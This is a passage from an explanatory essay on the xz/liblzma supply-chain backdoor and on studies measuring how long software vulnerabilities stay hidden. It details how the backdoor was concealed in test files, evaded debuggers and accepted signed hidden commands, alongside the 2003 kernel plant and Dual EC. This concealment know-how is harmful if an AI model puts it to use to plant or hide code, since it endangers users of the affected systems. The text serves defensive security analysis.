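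The rest was in two test files. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to check that its software can handle them. According to a note written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand, so there was no source code for them. A reviewer who opened one would expect gibberish. The altered build script unscrambled a second script from one test file, and the second script extracted compiled code from the other and added it to liblzma.

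The second script stopped unless it was running on Linux on an x86-64 processor, with a particular compiler and linker, as part of building a package for a Debian-style or Red Hat-style system. A developer who compiled xz on their own machine therefore got a clean library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, listed further conditions that the compiled code checked each time it ran. The program had to be sshd in its usual location, started without the settings that a terminal normally supplies, and with no sign of certain debugging tools, so an engineer who started sshd by hand to investigate a problem would probably see the problem disappear.

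Even on an infected server, only the attacker could use the backdoor. It worked as follows:

1. As sshd starts, the backdoor replaces the function that checks RSA signatures, a common kind of digital signature. Linux distributions lock the table of function addresses early on to prevent this kind of tampering, but Jansen's checksum feature runs just before the lock.
2. The attacker tries to log in with a certificate. The certificate contains a public key, which is a long, random-looking number, and the attacker hides an encrypted command in it.
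3. The server passes this key to the replaced function before it knows who is connecting.
4. The backdoor decrypts the command and checks for a signature made with the attacker's private key. If the signature is valid, the server runs the command. Otherwise the original function takes over and the login proceeds as usual.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who circulated an early analysis, pointed out that defenders couldn't write a reliable scanner for infected servers, because a test message would have to be signed with the attacker's private key. By contrast, Durumeric and colleagues could count servers vulnerable to Heartbleed because anyone could send the test message. The signature on each xz backdoor command also covered the server's identity key, so a defender who recorded a working command couldn't replay it against another server. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, later described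 this protection against replay as deliberate.

### Five weeks in public

Jia Tan added the test files on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Debian added it to "unstable", the version its developers use, on 26 February. Jia Tan then began writing to a Fedora developer to get the release into Fedora 40.

The backdoor ran into two problems almost at once. On 29 February a developer proposed that the systemd library stop loading liblzma at start-up, which would apparently have cut the backdoor off from sshd. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. On 4 March, the memory checker Valgrind began reporting errors on Red Hat's systems in the function where the backdoor began. The backdoor depended on a certain memory layout, which Fedora had just altered by changing a compiler setting.

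On 8 March, Jia Tan made a decoy change to the ordinary source code and presented it as the fix for the Valgrind errors. The real fix came the next day in new versions of the two test files. Jia Tan said that the old files had used random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. It could also pick up further malicious scripts from new test files, so the attacker would not need another excuse to rewrite old ones.

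On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and several previously unknown accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt it too, and Freund reported the backdoor to Debian.

The xz campaign lasted 29 months, from the first patch to Freund's public warning, but the malicious release was public for less than five weeks. People often say the backdoor took more than two years to find because they confuse it with the campaign. Before 23 February 2024, even a perfect reviewer would have found only some groundwork for a backdoor. The backdoor lasted far less time than Heartbleed, which went undiscovered for more than two years even though nobody was trying to hide it.

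### How Freund traced it

Freund wrote in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that he noticed the problem while measuring whether a colleague's change would slow PostgreSQL down, not while logging in. The differences he was measuring were only one or two percent, and his results were too noisy, so he checked what else the machine was doing and saw sshd using a surprising amount of processor time. Bots constantly try to log in to any machine on the open internet by guessing user names, but rejecting them should take almost no work. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) gives the usual version of the story, in which Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long.

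A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, pointed to an unnamed piece of code inside liblzma. This was strange, because sshd had no reason to compress anything during a login. Freund then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, Valgrind had reported strange errors in his automated tests of PostgreSQL. He had failed to explain them before he had to travel. The names in those reports matched what he was now seeing.

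He timed a login that was bound to fail. It took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. Even without a login, asking sshd for its help text took about half a second instead of the normal hundredth of a second. But the delay appeared only when he imitated the conditions under which systemd starts sshd.

Ordinary debuggers were unreliable, partly because the backdoor detected some of them. So Freund used a feature of Intel processors that records the exact path a program takes, and looked for the point where runs with and without the delay diverged. Most of the half-second delay came from the backdoor searching through the names of functions in sshd and its libraries. The attacker had disguised the list of names it was searching for, which made each comparison slow.

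To find out where the code came from, Freund first built liblzma from a copy of the repository. The library was clean because the repository lacked the altered build script. He then found the script in Debian's package, assumed that someone had compromised Debian, and began to write a report. Then he found the same script in xz's official release archives. He would normally have told the project's security contact, but he did not because the contact was Jia Tan.

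Freund alerted Debian and a private list of Linux distributors on 28 March and published his warning the next day. By his own account, he had become sure that something was wrong only a few days earlier. Once he had told others, Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script that checked whether a machine was likely to be affected. Freund said he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. When he published, he knew that the backdoor intercepted logins but not exactly what it let an attacker do.

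### Whether it was luck

Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says that the world "got really lucky", because the discovery came weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have incorporated the backdoor. (It was already in test versions, including the Fedora 40 beta.) Freund himself said that finding it "really required a lot of coincidences." In his comment and in the interview with Leventhal and Cantrill, he mentioned several:

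- He was doing performance work that month. Before other PostgreSQL releases he had mostly reviewed and polished code.
- His machine ran a development version of Debian, so it already had the malicious release.
- Bots could reach the machine, and he had turned off logins by password. Otherwise he might have blamed the load on password checking.
- The processor was slow for a single task and its speed boost was off, which made the delay longer than it would have been on his laptop.
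- He compiled PostgreSQL with the same setting that Fedora had just adopted, which set off the Valgrind errors.
- He remembered those errors. Without them, he wasn't sure he would have investigated.
- The attacker's code was slow. If it had been better optimised, he would probably have noticed nothing.

A list like this can make almost any discovery look improbable. Freund may have needed all of these things to find the backdoor that week, but other people could have found it in other ways. If 100 engineers came across such a clue and each had a 1 percent chance of pursuing it to the end, the formula for Linus's law gives a 63 percent chance that at least one would succeed.

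The weak point in that calculation is again the assumption of independence. The symptoms of an accidental flaw stay the same as more people encounter them, but Jia Tan could remove a symptom for everyone at once, and had already done so with the Valgrind errors. Freund wondered what would have happened if a version 5.6.2 had cut the delay to a few milliseconds. He wavered on how long the backdoor would then have lasted, but doubted that it would have been years. He thought that somebody investigating an actual break-in would most likely have traced it back to xz.

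Cantrill doubted that luck was the right word, and credited Freund's habit of digging into odd behaviour. Good evidence supports this view. Red Hat's testers saw the Valgrind errors on 4 March, but nobody there worked out what they meant before Jia Tan's fix arrived. Freund had also silenced the warning at first. Several people had a usable clue, but only Freund is known to have traced it to the backdoor.

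Cantrill also argued that open source deserved some of the credit because it let a curious outsider find the cause within days. That seems right for the second half of the investigation. Freund traced the delay to liblzma by watching compiled programs run, which he could have done with closed software as well. But because the source was open, he could then build the library himself, compare the archive with the repository, and look up who had added the test files and when. The files had appeared about a day before the release, and no test used them. With a closed product, he would have had to report the slow library to its vendor, where the attacker might have been the person reading the report.

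Cantrill also suggested that openness had forced the attacker into elaborate concealment, which caused the delay. Freund disagreed, saying that the tricks in the build process had no effect on the running program and that the delay came from how the backdoor got from liblzma into sshd. He thought the attacker could even have put the build script in the public repository without anyone noticing. Openness also let a stranger become maintainer by doing free work for a tired volunteer.

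### Other checks that might have caught it

The simplest check is to compare each release archive with the repository. This would have revealed Jia Tan's build script, but also many harmless generated files, and someone would have had to read them all. Building directly from the repository makes this comparison unnecessary, and Arch Linux switched to doing so for xz on the day Freund reported the backdoor. Reproducible builds let outsiders confirm that a compiled program matches its source, but anyone who rebuilt xz from the malicious archive would have got the same backdoor.

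A more general check is to restrict what each stage of a build may do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that warns when a stage touches files it should not use. The researchers gave it a rule that compiling xz should not involve the folder of test files. Foreman then flagged exactly the two files that contained the backdoor, without any information about how the backdoor worked. A project could reasonably have adopted this rule in 2023, since source code and test data are normally separate. But the researchers wrote the rule knowing where the attacker had hidden the code, and an attacker who knew of the rule could have hidden it elsewhere.

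AI systems can also compare the compiled versions of two releases. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarised how liblzma had changed between versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged them malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes harmless from its own. The results are encouraging, but the attack was famous long before the test and the models had probably read about it in training, so a fair test would need a backdoor that nobody had written about.

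The change to systemd would have stopped the attack on sshd without revealing it. The backdoor would have stayed in liblzma, unable to reach sshd, and Jia Tan would still have been a trusted maintainer with time to find another route.

### Two earlier plants

In November 2003 someone tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The developers kept the main copy of the code in BitKeeper, and a second server offered a converted copy to people who preferred another tool, CVS. The attacker broke into the second server and added two lines to a function that programs call often. The lines looked like a check that rejected an odd combination of options when the administrator used it. But they had one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so they made the user the administrator instead of checking whether the user already was. The attacker also added brackets that stop compilers from warning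 about this common mistake.

The company behind BitKeeper routinely checked the copied files against the originals, and the altered file failed the check within about a day. The company's head, Larry McVoy, first reported it as a problem with the copy. Other developers then read the two lines and realised what the code did. The check worked because the attacker had no authority to change the kernel, so the change was missing from the main copy. The same check would not have stopped Jia Tan from adding the test files to xz, because a maintainer's changes are in the main copy.

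The other case is Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA) was its main designer. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. Dual EC produces them with two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working backwards to find the number is infeasible. In each round the generator has a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* and uses the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number.

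Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. They see an output, recover the point *sQ* from it, and multiply by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces from then on. The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, but they only have to try about 65,000 possibilities.

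Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST withdrew Dual EC in 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency knows *e*.

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own value of *Q*. According to Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), attackers broke into Juniper in 2012 and replaced critical constants in the generator, which let them decrypt customers' private network traffic through the firewalls. Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have protected its customers, but a bug skipped that step. In December 2015, more than three years after the break-in, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised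 code. The code included a second backdoor, a master password that looked like a line of debugging text.

Reading the generator's code was little help in detecting the altered constant. A reviewer with all of Juniper's source code would have seen one long, random-looking number replaced by another. No test on the number itself can show whether somebody knows the matching *e*. A reviewer could notice only that the number had changed and that no one at the company could explain why.

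### What is still unknown

Researchers have learned a good deal about how the xz backdoor worked but little about who made it. According to Mastronardi's book, updated in July 2026, nobody has identified the operator. Some people looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes, but the project's website, Tukaani, gives mundane explanations for these, such as one person recording a change in another's name with permission. Collin also went back through the code changes and saw no sign that Jia Tan had forged his name. This matters for a change of 28 February 2024 that disabled a security feature of the xz program through a tiny typing error. The record lists Collin as its committer, and Cox had guessed that he overlooked the error. It is still unclear what the attacker wanted from that change.

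The campaign was probably cheap relative to its potential value. Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time cost less than a million dollars, and that developing the backdoor cost perhaps another million. Secret access to most Linux servers might be worth billions. That difference makes other attempts likely, and in April 2024 two open-source foundations warned of a similar, unsuccessful campaign against JavaScript projects. Freund assumed that a team this patient would have started on several projects at once and might have dropped the others after succeeding with xz. He doubted that anyone could find the abandoned attempts now, because rude demands for a new maintainer look much the same whether they come from ordinary users or an intelligence agency.

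As with accidental flaws, we know only about the backdoors that someone found. Cox concludes that either people were extremely lucky to discover the very first major attack of this kind by accident within a few weeks, or they have missed others. If a backdoor like this one has a 50 percent chance of discovery, one known case suggests roughly one more that nobody has found. If the chance is 2 percent, it suggests about 49. The higher estimate is more plausible if finding the xz backdoor took extraordinary luck, but a single case is very weak evidence for either estimate, and xz may have been the only such backdoor.

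## Measurements of how long flaws stay hidden

The xz backdoor stayed hidden for five weeks, Heartbleed for two years and Shellshock for 25 years, so we can't judge what is typical from famous cases. To estimate a typical time, researchers use a project's records to date all of its known vulnerabilities. Most of the published averages fall between two and seven years. They differ mainly because researchers measured from different starting points and counted different kinds of flaws. They also share a bias that probably makes them all too low.

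### Dating a mistake from its repair

Alexopoulos and colleagues matched 5,914 CVEs to the changes that fixed them in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, OpenSSL and Chromium. They used the date of the fix as the end of each flaw's lifetime. The start was harder to date because, for most of these flaws, nobody had recorded which change introduced them.

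Version-control systems have a "blame" command, which lists who last changed each line of a file and when. If a fix replaces a faulty line, blame gives a plausible date for the mistake. That date can be too late, because someone may have edited the line for an unrelated reason after the mistake. Many fixes, including Heartbleed's, only add a missing check, so there is no faulty line to look up. For additions, Alexopoulos and colleagues looked up the lines just before and after the added code. A fix usually led them to several earlier changes, so they averaged the dates, weighting each change by the number of lines traced to it. If three lines trace back to a change made 1,000 days before the fix, and one line to a change made 200 days before it, the flaw's estimated lifetime is (3 × 1,000 + 200) / 4 = 800 days.

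They tested this method on 1,171 CVEs for which developers or other researchers had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days, and the estimates were on average 117 days too long. The errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 933 days, so the method is a poor guide to any single flaw. But overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in groups. The margin of error on the average is about 176 days either way for 100 flaws and about 395 days for 20 flaws, which was the most they would accept.

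It is difficult to identify the exact change that introduced a flaw. The developers of VCCFinder, an earlier tool for this, checked a sample of its answers by hand and judged 96 percent of them correct. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested its method on cases where the change was already known, it was right only about 40 percent of the time.

Excluding fixes that touched no C or C++ code left 5,436 lifetimes. The average was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Chromium's vulnerabilities lasted 758 days on average, Firefox's 1,339, the Linux kernel's 1,733 and OpenSSL's 2,602. The longest average was 3,169 days, almost nine years, for tcpdump, a program that records network traffic. Heartbleed lasted two years and three months, well below the OpenSSL average.

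Vulnerability lifetimes closely followed the average age of a project's code, and a project whose code is mostly two years old can't have many eight-year-old flaws. The short lifetimes of Chromium's vulnerabilities therefore don't prove that it has better reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest comparing projects by the gap between the age of their code and the lifetime of their vulnerabilities.

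### A constant chance of discovery

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. The formula for the density at a lifetime of *x* days is

*f*(*x*) = (1/1501.47) · *e*^(−*x*/1501.47)

and the share of flaws that last longer than *t* days is therefore

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/1501.47)

Setting *S*(*t*) = 0.5 gives *t* = 1501.47 × ln 2, so half of the flaws are gone after about 1,041 days. Ten years is about 3,652 days, and *e*^(−3652/1501.47) is 0.088, so about 9 percent of the flaws last longer than a decade. If a program shipped with 50 such vulnerabilities, four or five would still be there after ten years.

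If the lifetimes of flaws follow an exponential distribution, developers fix about 22 percent of the remaining flaws each year, regardless of their age. A flaw that has survived a decade would then be no harder to find than a new one.

The curve fits very well up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94 percent of the data, and reasonably well up to 5,000 days. Beyond 6,000 days, there are fewer flaws than the curve predicts, probably because little of the code was old enough to contain them. In 2020, a project that began in 2008 could not have had a flaw older than 12 years. The shortage of very old flaws is therefore poor evidence that flaws rarely last that long.

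The assumption of a constant chance of discovery also looks doubtful for young flaws. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, measured how often changes to the Linux kernel later needed repair. (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the analysis and wrote nearly all of the text under Beale's direction.) Kernel developers usually tag a fix with the name of the earlier change it repairs, so Beale could count repairs by the age of the code. In 2025, fixes less than a month old were themselves repaired at a rate of 275 per 1,000 a year, compared with 9.7 for fixes between one and three years old and 2.0 for those older than five years.

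If every flaw had the same constant chance of discovery and a four-year average lifetime, the rate would fall by about 40 percent in the first two years, but it fell about 28-fold. The natural explanation is that some flaws are far easier to find than others. Developers find the easy ones within weeks, and the remaining flaws are mostly hard to find. This early drop probably doesn't show up in CVE data because developers catch many bugs before a release, and such bugs seldom receive a CVE. So a twenty-year-old flaw is probably harder to find than a typical new one, despite the exponential curve.

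### Longer lifetimes, and no visible effect of fuzzing

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year between 2008 and 2020, even though security tools improved a great deal over that period. Lifetimes clearly rose in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, but stayed roughly level in Firefox.

Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely reason for the rise in the average age of fixed flaws was that the code was getting older while developers kept introducing flaws as fast as before. A more optimistic explanation is that developers were introducing fewer new flaws and working through the old ones. A kernel developer had suggested this in 2010, when new static analysis tools were turning up very old flaws. But if new flaws were becoming rare, short lifetimes should have become rare too, which would have changed the shape of the distribution.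 Instead, the distribution stayed exponential as it stretched toward longer lifetimes.

Encouragingly, vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code around them, and the gap was widening in a few projects, including Chromium. The researchers suggested that some old code had few vulnerabilities left. Another possible explanation was that people had stopped looking there, but the researchers thought this unlikely.

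Beale's 2026 figures for the Linux kernel suggest that its older code had long contained many undiscovered flaws. Between April and September, ordinary kernel code that was one to four years old needed fixes at 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate for its age. For code five to ten years old, the rate was roughly 4 to 6 times normal.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that a flaw's type made no significant difference to its lifetime. Some types seemed to last longer when all projects were pooled, but only because they were more common in projects where flaws of every type last longer. The difference disappeared within Linux, Firefox and Chromium.

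Other studies have found that how long a flaw stays hidden depends on its type. In 2017 Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, reported median lifetimes from 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form, to 781 days for buffer overflows. They report that the differences remained when they balanced the data across projects. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, found large differences within the Linux kernel alone. Race conditions, which are timing errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. Bugs in which the kernel follows an empty pointer, usually crashing it, lasted 2.2 years. Qu's method of sorting bugs by keywords in developers' messages was crude, but the sample was very large. Timing errors were also the longest-lived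 type in Alexopoulos and colleagues' kernel data, though not by a significant margin. Timing errors probably last longer than other flaws, but the project seems to matter more than the type.

Li and Paxson found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a vulnerability's severity score and its lifetime. This makes sense if people find flaws more or less at random, because nobody can prioritize a dangerous flaw before knowing it exists.

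Modern fuzzers and sanitizers spread through open-source projects from around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to uncover many very old flaws at first, raising the average lifetime for a while, and then to lower it by catching new flaws early. They compared the kernel's memory errors, which fuzzers are good at finding, with its other vulnerabilities. The trends for the two groups did not differ noticeably through 2020, and neither showed the expected rise and fall.

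One reason is that nobody finishes fuzzing a complex system. Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another batch in 2019, after resuming the work. In 2020 a new fuzzer called USBFuzz found still more in the same code. A second reason is that CVEs miss much of the benefit of fuzzing. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by syzkaller, the fuzzer that syzbot runs. Most of these never received a CVE, in some cases because the fix came before the next release. When a fuzzer catches a flaw that early, the flaw is left out of the sample, so the average lifetime of the remaining CVEs does not fall.

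### Why the studies disagree

Several other teams have measured lifetimes, using different methods. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security, through 15 versions. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied cryptographic libraries. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) covered the public archives from which programmers download packages. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) looked at older versions of the Linux kernel that developers keep repairing for years for users who prefer not to upgrade.

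| Study | Flaws | Start of clock | End of clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 CVEs in 11 projects | estimated date of the faulty change | fix | mean 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects | last edit to the repaired lines | fix | median project 1.2 years |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD vulnerabilities present at the start of the study | first version studied | fix | median at least 2.6 years |
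| Blessing and colleagues | 201 CVEs in three cryptographic libraries | first affected release | repaired release | median 4.2 years |
| Akhavani and colleagues | reported flaws in eight package archives | first affected release | repaired release | means from 2.3 to 4.0 years |
| Qu | about 124,000 kernel bugs of all kinds | faulty change | fix | mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 kernel CVEs | faulty change | fix in each older version | median 5.4 years |
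| Beale | about 18,700 fixes for kernel CVEs | faulty change | fix | median 3.1 to 3.4 years in 2022–25, 4.9 in 2026 |

The last three rows all describe the Linux kernel, and their medians range from eight months to more than five years.

Qu's figure is the lowest because it covers every kind of bug. Only 158 of the bugs had a CVE number. Ordinary bugs more often have symptoms that users report, unlike the Linux firewall flaw, and developers fix many of these bugs before users see them.

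Przymus and colleagues' figure is the highest partly because they measured until the fix reached each older version. They also counted a flaw once for every version it affected, which gives old and widespread flaws more weight. The median was 7.3 years in version 5.4 of the kernel, the oldest they studied, and 3.0 years in version 6.12, the newest. They conclude that developers fix newer kernels sooner, but part of the difference probably comes from the dates of the sample. Most flaws in version 5.4 were in the code by its release in 2019, and the CVEs in the study date from 2024 onwards, so those flaws were bound to look old. Severe flaws were again not fixed sooner, although one might expect developers to hurry once they know about a dangerous flaw. The median was 2,115 days for "critical" flaws and 1,562 for "low" ones.

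Li and Paxson estimated a lower limit on how long each vulnerability had existed. They counted from the most recent edit to any repaired line, even if that edit was unrelated to the flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this method on vulnerabilities whose start dates were known and found that it underestimated their lifetimes by 347 days on average. Even by this measure, a third of Li and Paxson's vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years, and one in Kerberos had lasted more than 21 years.

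Blessing and colleagues measured each vulnerability's lifetime from the first affected release, because nobody can attack code that users don't have yet. This gives somewhat shorter lifetimes than counting from the code change that introduced the flaw. The median lifetimes in the three libraries they studied were 1.7 years for GnuTLS, 4.1 for OpenSSL and 12.4 for Mozilla's NSS.

The average also depends on which years are included. Qu first looked only at bugs fixed in 2025 and got an average of 2.8 years. Including every tagged fix since 2005 lowered the average to 2.1 years. The average for networking code fell from about five years to 2.9, because developers had fixed a backlog of very old networking bugs in 2025.

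Grouping bugs by the year they entered the code is even more misleading. In Qu's data, developers found none of the bugs from 2010 within a year, but 69 percent of those from 2022. Much of this change is probably an illusion, although Qu calls it real progress and thinks that fuzzers, sanitizers and extra reviewers probably explain it. Kernel developers hardly used the tags in 2010, so Qu's method would usually miss a bug that was introduced that year and fixed within months. Even in 2015, according to Beale, only 4 percent of kernel changes carried the tag.

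The 69 percent for 2022 is too high for a different reason. It is a share of only the bugs found by January 2026, so it leaves out any bug from 2022 that takes longer to find. Qu warns that this effect, called right-censoring, distorts the average lifetimes, and it also distorts this percentage. Beale compared repair rates for code of the same age and found them nearly constant from 2019 to 2025.

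Akhavani and colleagues found the opposite change in the package archives, where the average lifetime rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days over the years they studied. They see this as a possible sign of declining security. Like the rise that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, it may largely reflect the age of the code, since an archive that has been open for five years can't contain a ten-year-old flaw.

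### Whether more readers shorten the time

Linus's law predicts that flaws disappear sooner where more people look at the code. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009), the best-known test, studied the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files that fewer had changed.

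This finding challenges the expectation that many contributors make code safe, but it doesn't refute the law. Files that many people edit tend to be large and important, so they have more room for mistakes and attract more people looking for vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams also counted the people who changed a file, and those people weren't necessarily reviewing it. They studied where vulnerabilities turned up and didn't measure how long they lasted.

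Akhavani and colleagues checked whether vulnerability lifetimes got shorter over time as the package archives gained contributors. In most archives, lifetimes got longer. This is also weak evidence, because the archives were getting older over the same years.

Qu's comparison of parts of the kernel fits the law better. Bugs lasted 4.2 years on average in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used inside cars, and 4.0 years in the code for SCTP, a little-used internet protocol. They lasted 1.4 years in graphics code and 1.1 in BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. Qu's explanation is that few people test the niche protocols, while graphics and BPF probably have dedicated fuzzing. But graphics and BPF code may also be newer, which Qu did not adjust for.

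Measurements of closed software are scarcer because outsiders can't see when a faulty change was made, though they can still measure how quickly vulnerabilities are found. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of data on open and closed software. They found that external factors, such as how familiar people were with a program, affected the rate of discovery much more than properties of the software itself, such as its quality. New software tends to have a "honeymoon" before anyone reports its first vulnerability, because attackers first have to learn how it works.

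The kernel's old code stayed the same in 2026, but many new people began to search it, often with AI tools. In the last three months of 2025, first-time contributors made 258 fixes to code more than six months old, by Beale's count. Between July and September 2026, they made 3,149. Fixes by established contributors also nearly doubled, from 1,500 to 2,888. After correcting for better record-keeping, Beale estimates that developers were fixing code of this age at about three times the normal rate.

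The increase was larger in the central parts of the kernel than in drivers, although the central parts had received the most review and fuzzing. Many readers had therefore missed a large number of flaws over many years. Extra readers barely help if each has almost no chance of noticing the flaw. Both the number of readers and each reader's chance of noticing a flaw probably rose in 2026, since the newcomers were actively searching and many had better tools, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

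### Flaws that somebody already knew about

All of these lifetimes end with a public fix, so they can't show how long someone else may have known about the flaw. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained rare evidence on this. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart analysed more than 200 exploits (working methods of attack) dating from 2002 to 2016, for vulnerabilities that their finders had kept private. The report does not name who supplied the exploits, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

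On average, a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years after its private discovery. According to a summary by the blogger Patrick Durusau, a quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. These figures don't include the time a flaw was in the code before anyone found it. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a vulnerability that predicted how long it would stay secret, though they suggested comparing open and closed software in future work.

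*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* also estimates that other people find and publish about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a private stockpile within a year. That figure is hard to extrapolate, because a steady 5.7 percent a year would give an average life of about 17 years, far more than the 6.9 years the study measured. One possible reason for the gap is that a stockpile at any moment consists largely of flaws that have already survived for a while.

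Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities had a second independent finder within a year. They reached this much higher estimate by examining more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL for cases where a second person reported the same flaw.

Both estimates could be right, because they describe different flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted reports to projects where many researchers were looking for flaws at the same time, often with similar tools and sometimes for rewards. Heartbleed, for example, was discovered twice within two weeks. The RAND exploits came from specialists who wanted flaws that others would overlook, and who presumably didn't write exploits for flaws that seemed about to become public. RAND's method could also detect a second finder only if that person went public. Lawfare's *Adding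 Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy are concerned with how often a rival intelligence agency finds the same flaw and also keeps quiet. No public data shows how often this happens. Lawfare also notes that RAND's sample was small and may have been unusual.

A third approach is to look for attacks that began before the vulnerability they exploited was publicly known. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for malicious files from such attacks in records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that had been exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest for about two and a half years.

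This is much shorter than RAND's 6.9 years, as one would expect. The measurement starts with the first attack in Symantec's records, but the attacker must have known about the flaw before then. Using an exploit also risks exposing it, so exploited flaws probably become public sooner than those that someone keeps without using. The sample also excludes attacks that left no file behind and vulnerabilities that were still secret in 2012.

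### The missing flaws

Like the famous cases, the studies of public vulnerabilities leave out the flaws that nobody has found, which can make the average lifetime look much shorter than it is. Suppose a program ships with 100 flaws. Half are easy to find and last one year on average, and the other half are hard to find and last 30 years on average. Ten years later, someone measures the lifetimes of all the flaws found so far. These include practically all 50 easy flaws but only about 14 of the hard ones, which happened to turn up early. The average lifetime in this sample is about 1.8 years, while the true average for all 100 flaws is 15.5 years. Someone with only this sample couldn't tell that about 36 flaws remain.

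The rate of discovery might indicate whether many flaws remain hidden, since discoveries in a fixed body of code should slow down as the supply runs out. In 2005, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found no clear evidence of a slowdown and could not rule out that the rate stays constant for long periods. A year later, Ozment and Schechter found a slow decline in OpenBSD. About 62 percent of the vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years had been in the code at the start of the study. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added Firefox. It concluded that both became more secure, though today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

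A slowdown is ambiguous, however, because people may simply be searching less, or may have found everything that their methods can find. Beale puts this as a formula. If a piece of code starts with *B* flaws, and people find each remaining one at a rate of *h*(*u*) when the code has reached age *u*, the expected number found by age *a* is

*D*(*a*) = *B* · [1 − *e*^(−∫*h*(*u*)d*u*)]

with the integral running from 0 to *a*. A record of past discoveries gives only *D*. Many flaws with a low rate of discovery can produce the same record as few flaws with a high one, so the record alone can't tell us *B*.

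A sudden change in *h* does reveal something about *B*. When searching improved in 2026, the median age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose to 4.9 years, and the share older than ten years rose from about 16 to 25 percent. This shows that people had not already found nearly all the flaws in the kernel's old code. Estimates of kernel flaw lifetimes made in 2025 were too low because many of the oldest flaws weren't in the data yet. The new figure may be too low for the same reason. By September 2026 the rate of fixes was still rising, and Beale saw no sign that flaws were running out in code of any age.

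Code lifetime is only an upper limit on detection latency, so using it can also make the averages too high. The RAND exploits show that years can pass between a flaw's first discovery and its fix. But this error can't exceed the lifetime itself, whereas a flaw missing from the data could stay hidden for decades. The true average latency is therefore probably longer than the published averages, although nobody knows by how much.

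Hardly any measurements exist of how long planted flaws stay hidden. Akhavani and colleagues found that almost half of the reports for NPM, the main archive of JavaScript packages, concerned packages uploaded to attack users. The archives delete such packages, so researchers can no longer examine their code. Most were probably much cruder than the xz backdoor. There are too few known backdoors of that quality to calculate an average lifetime.

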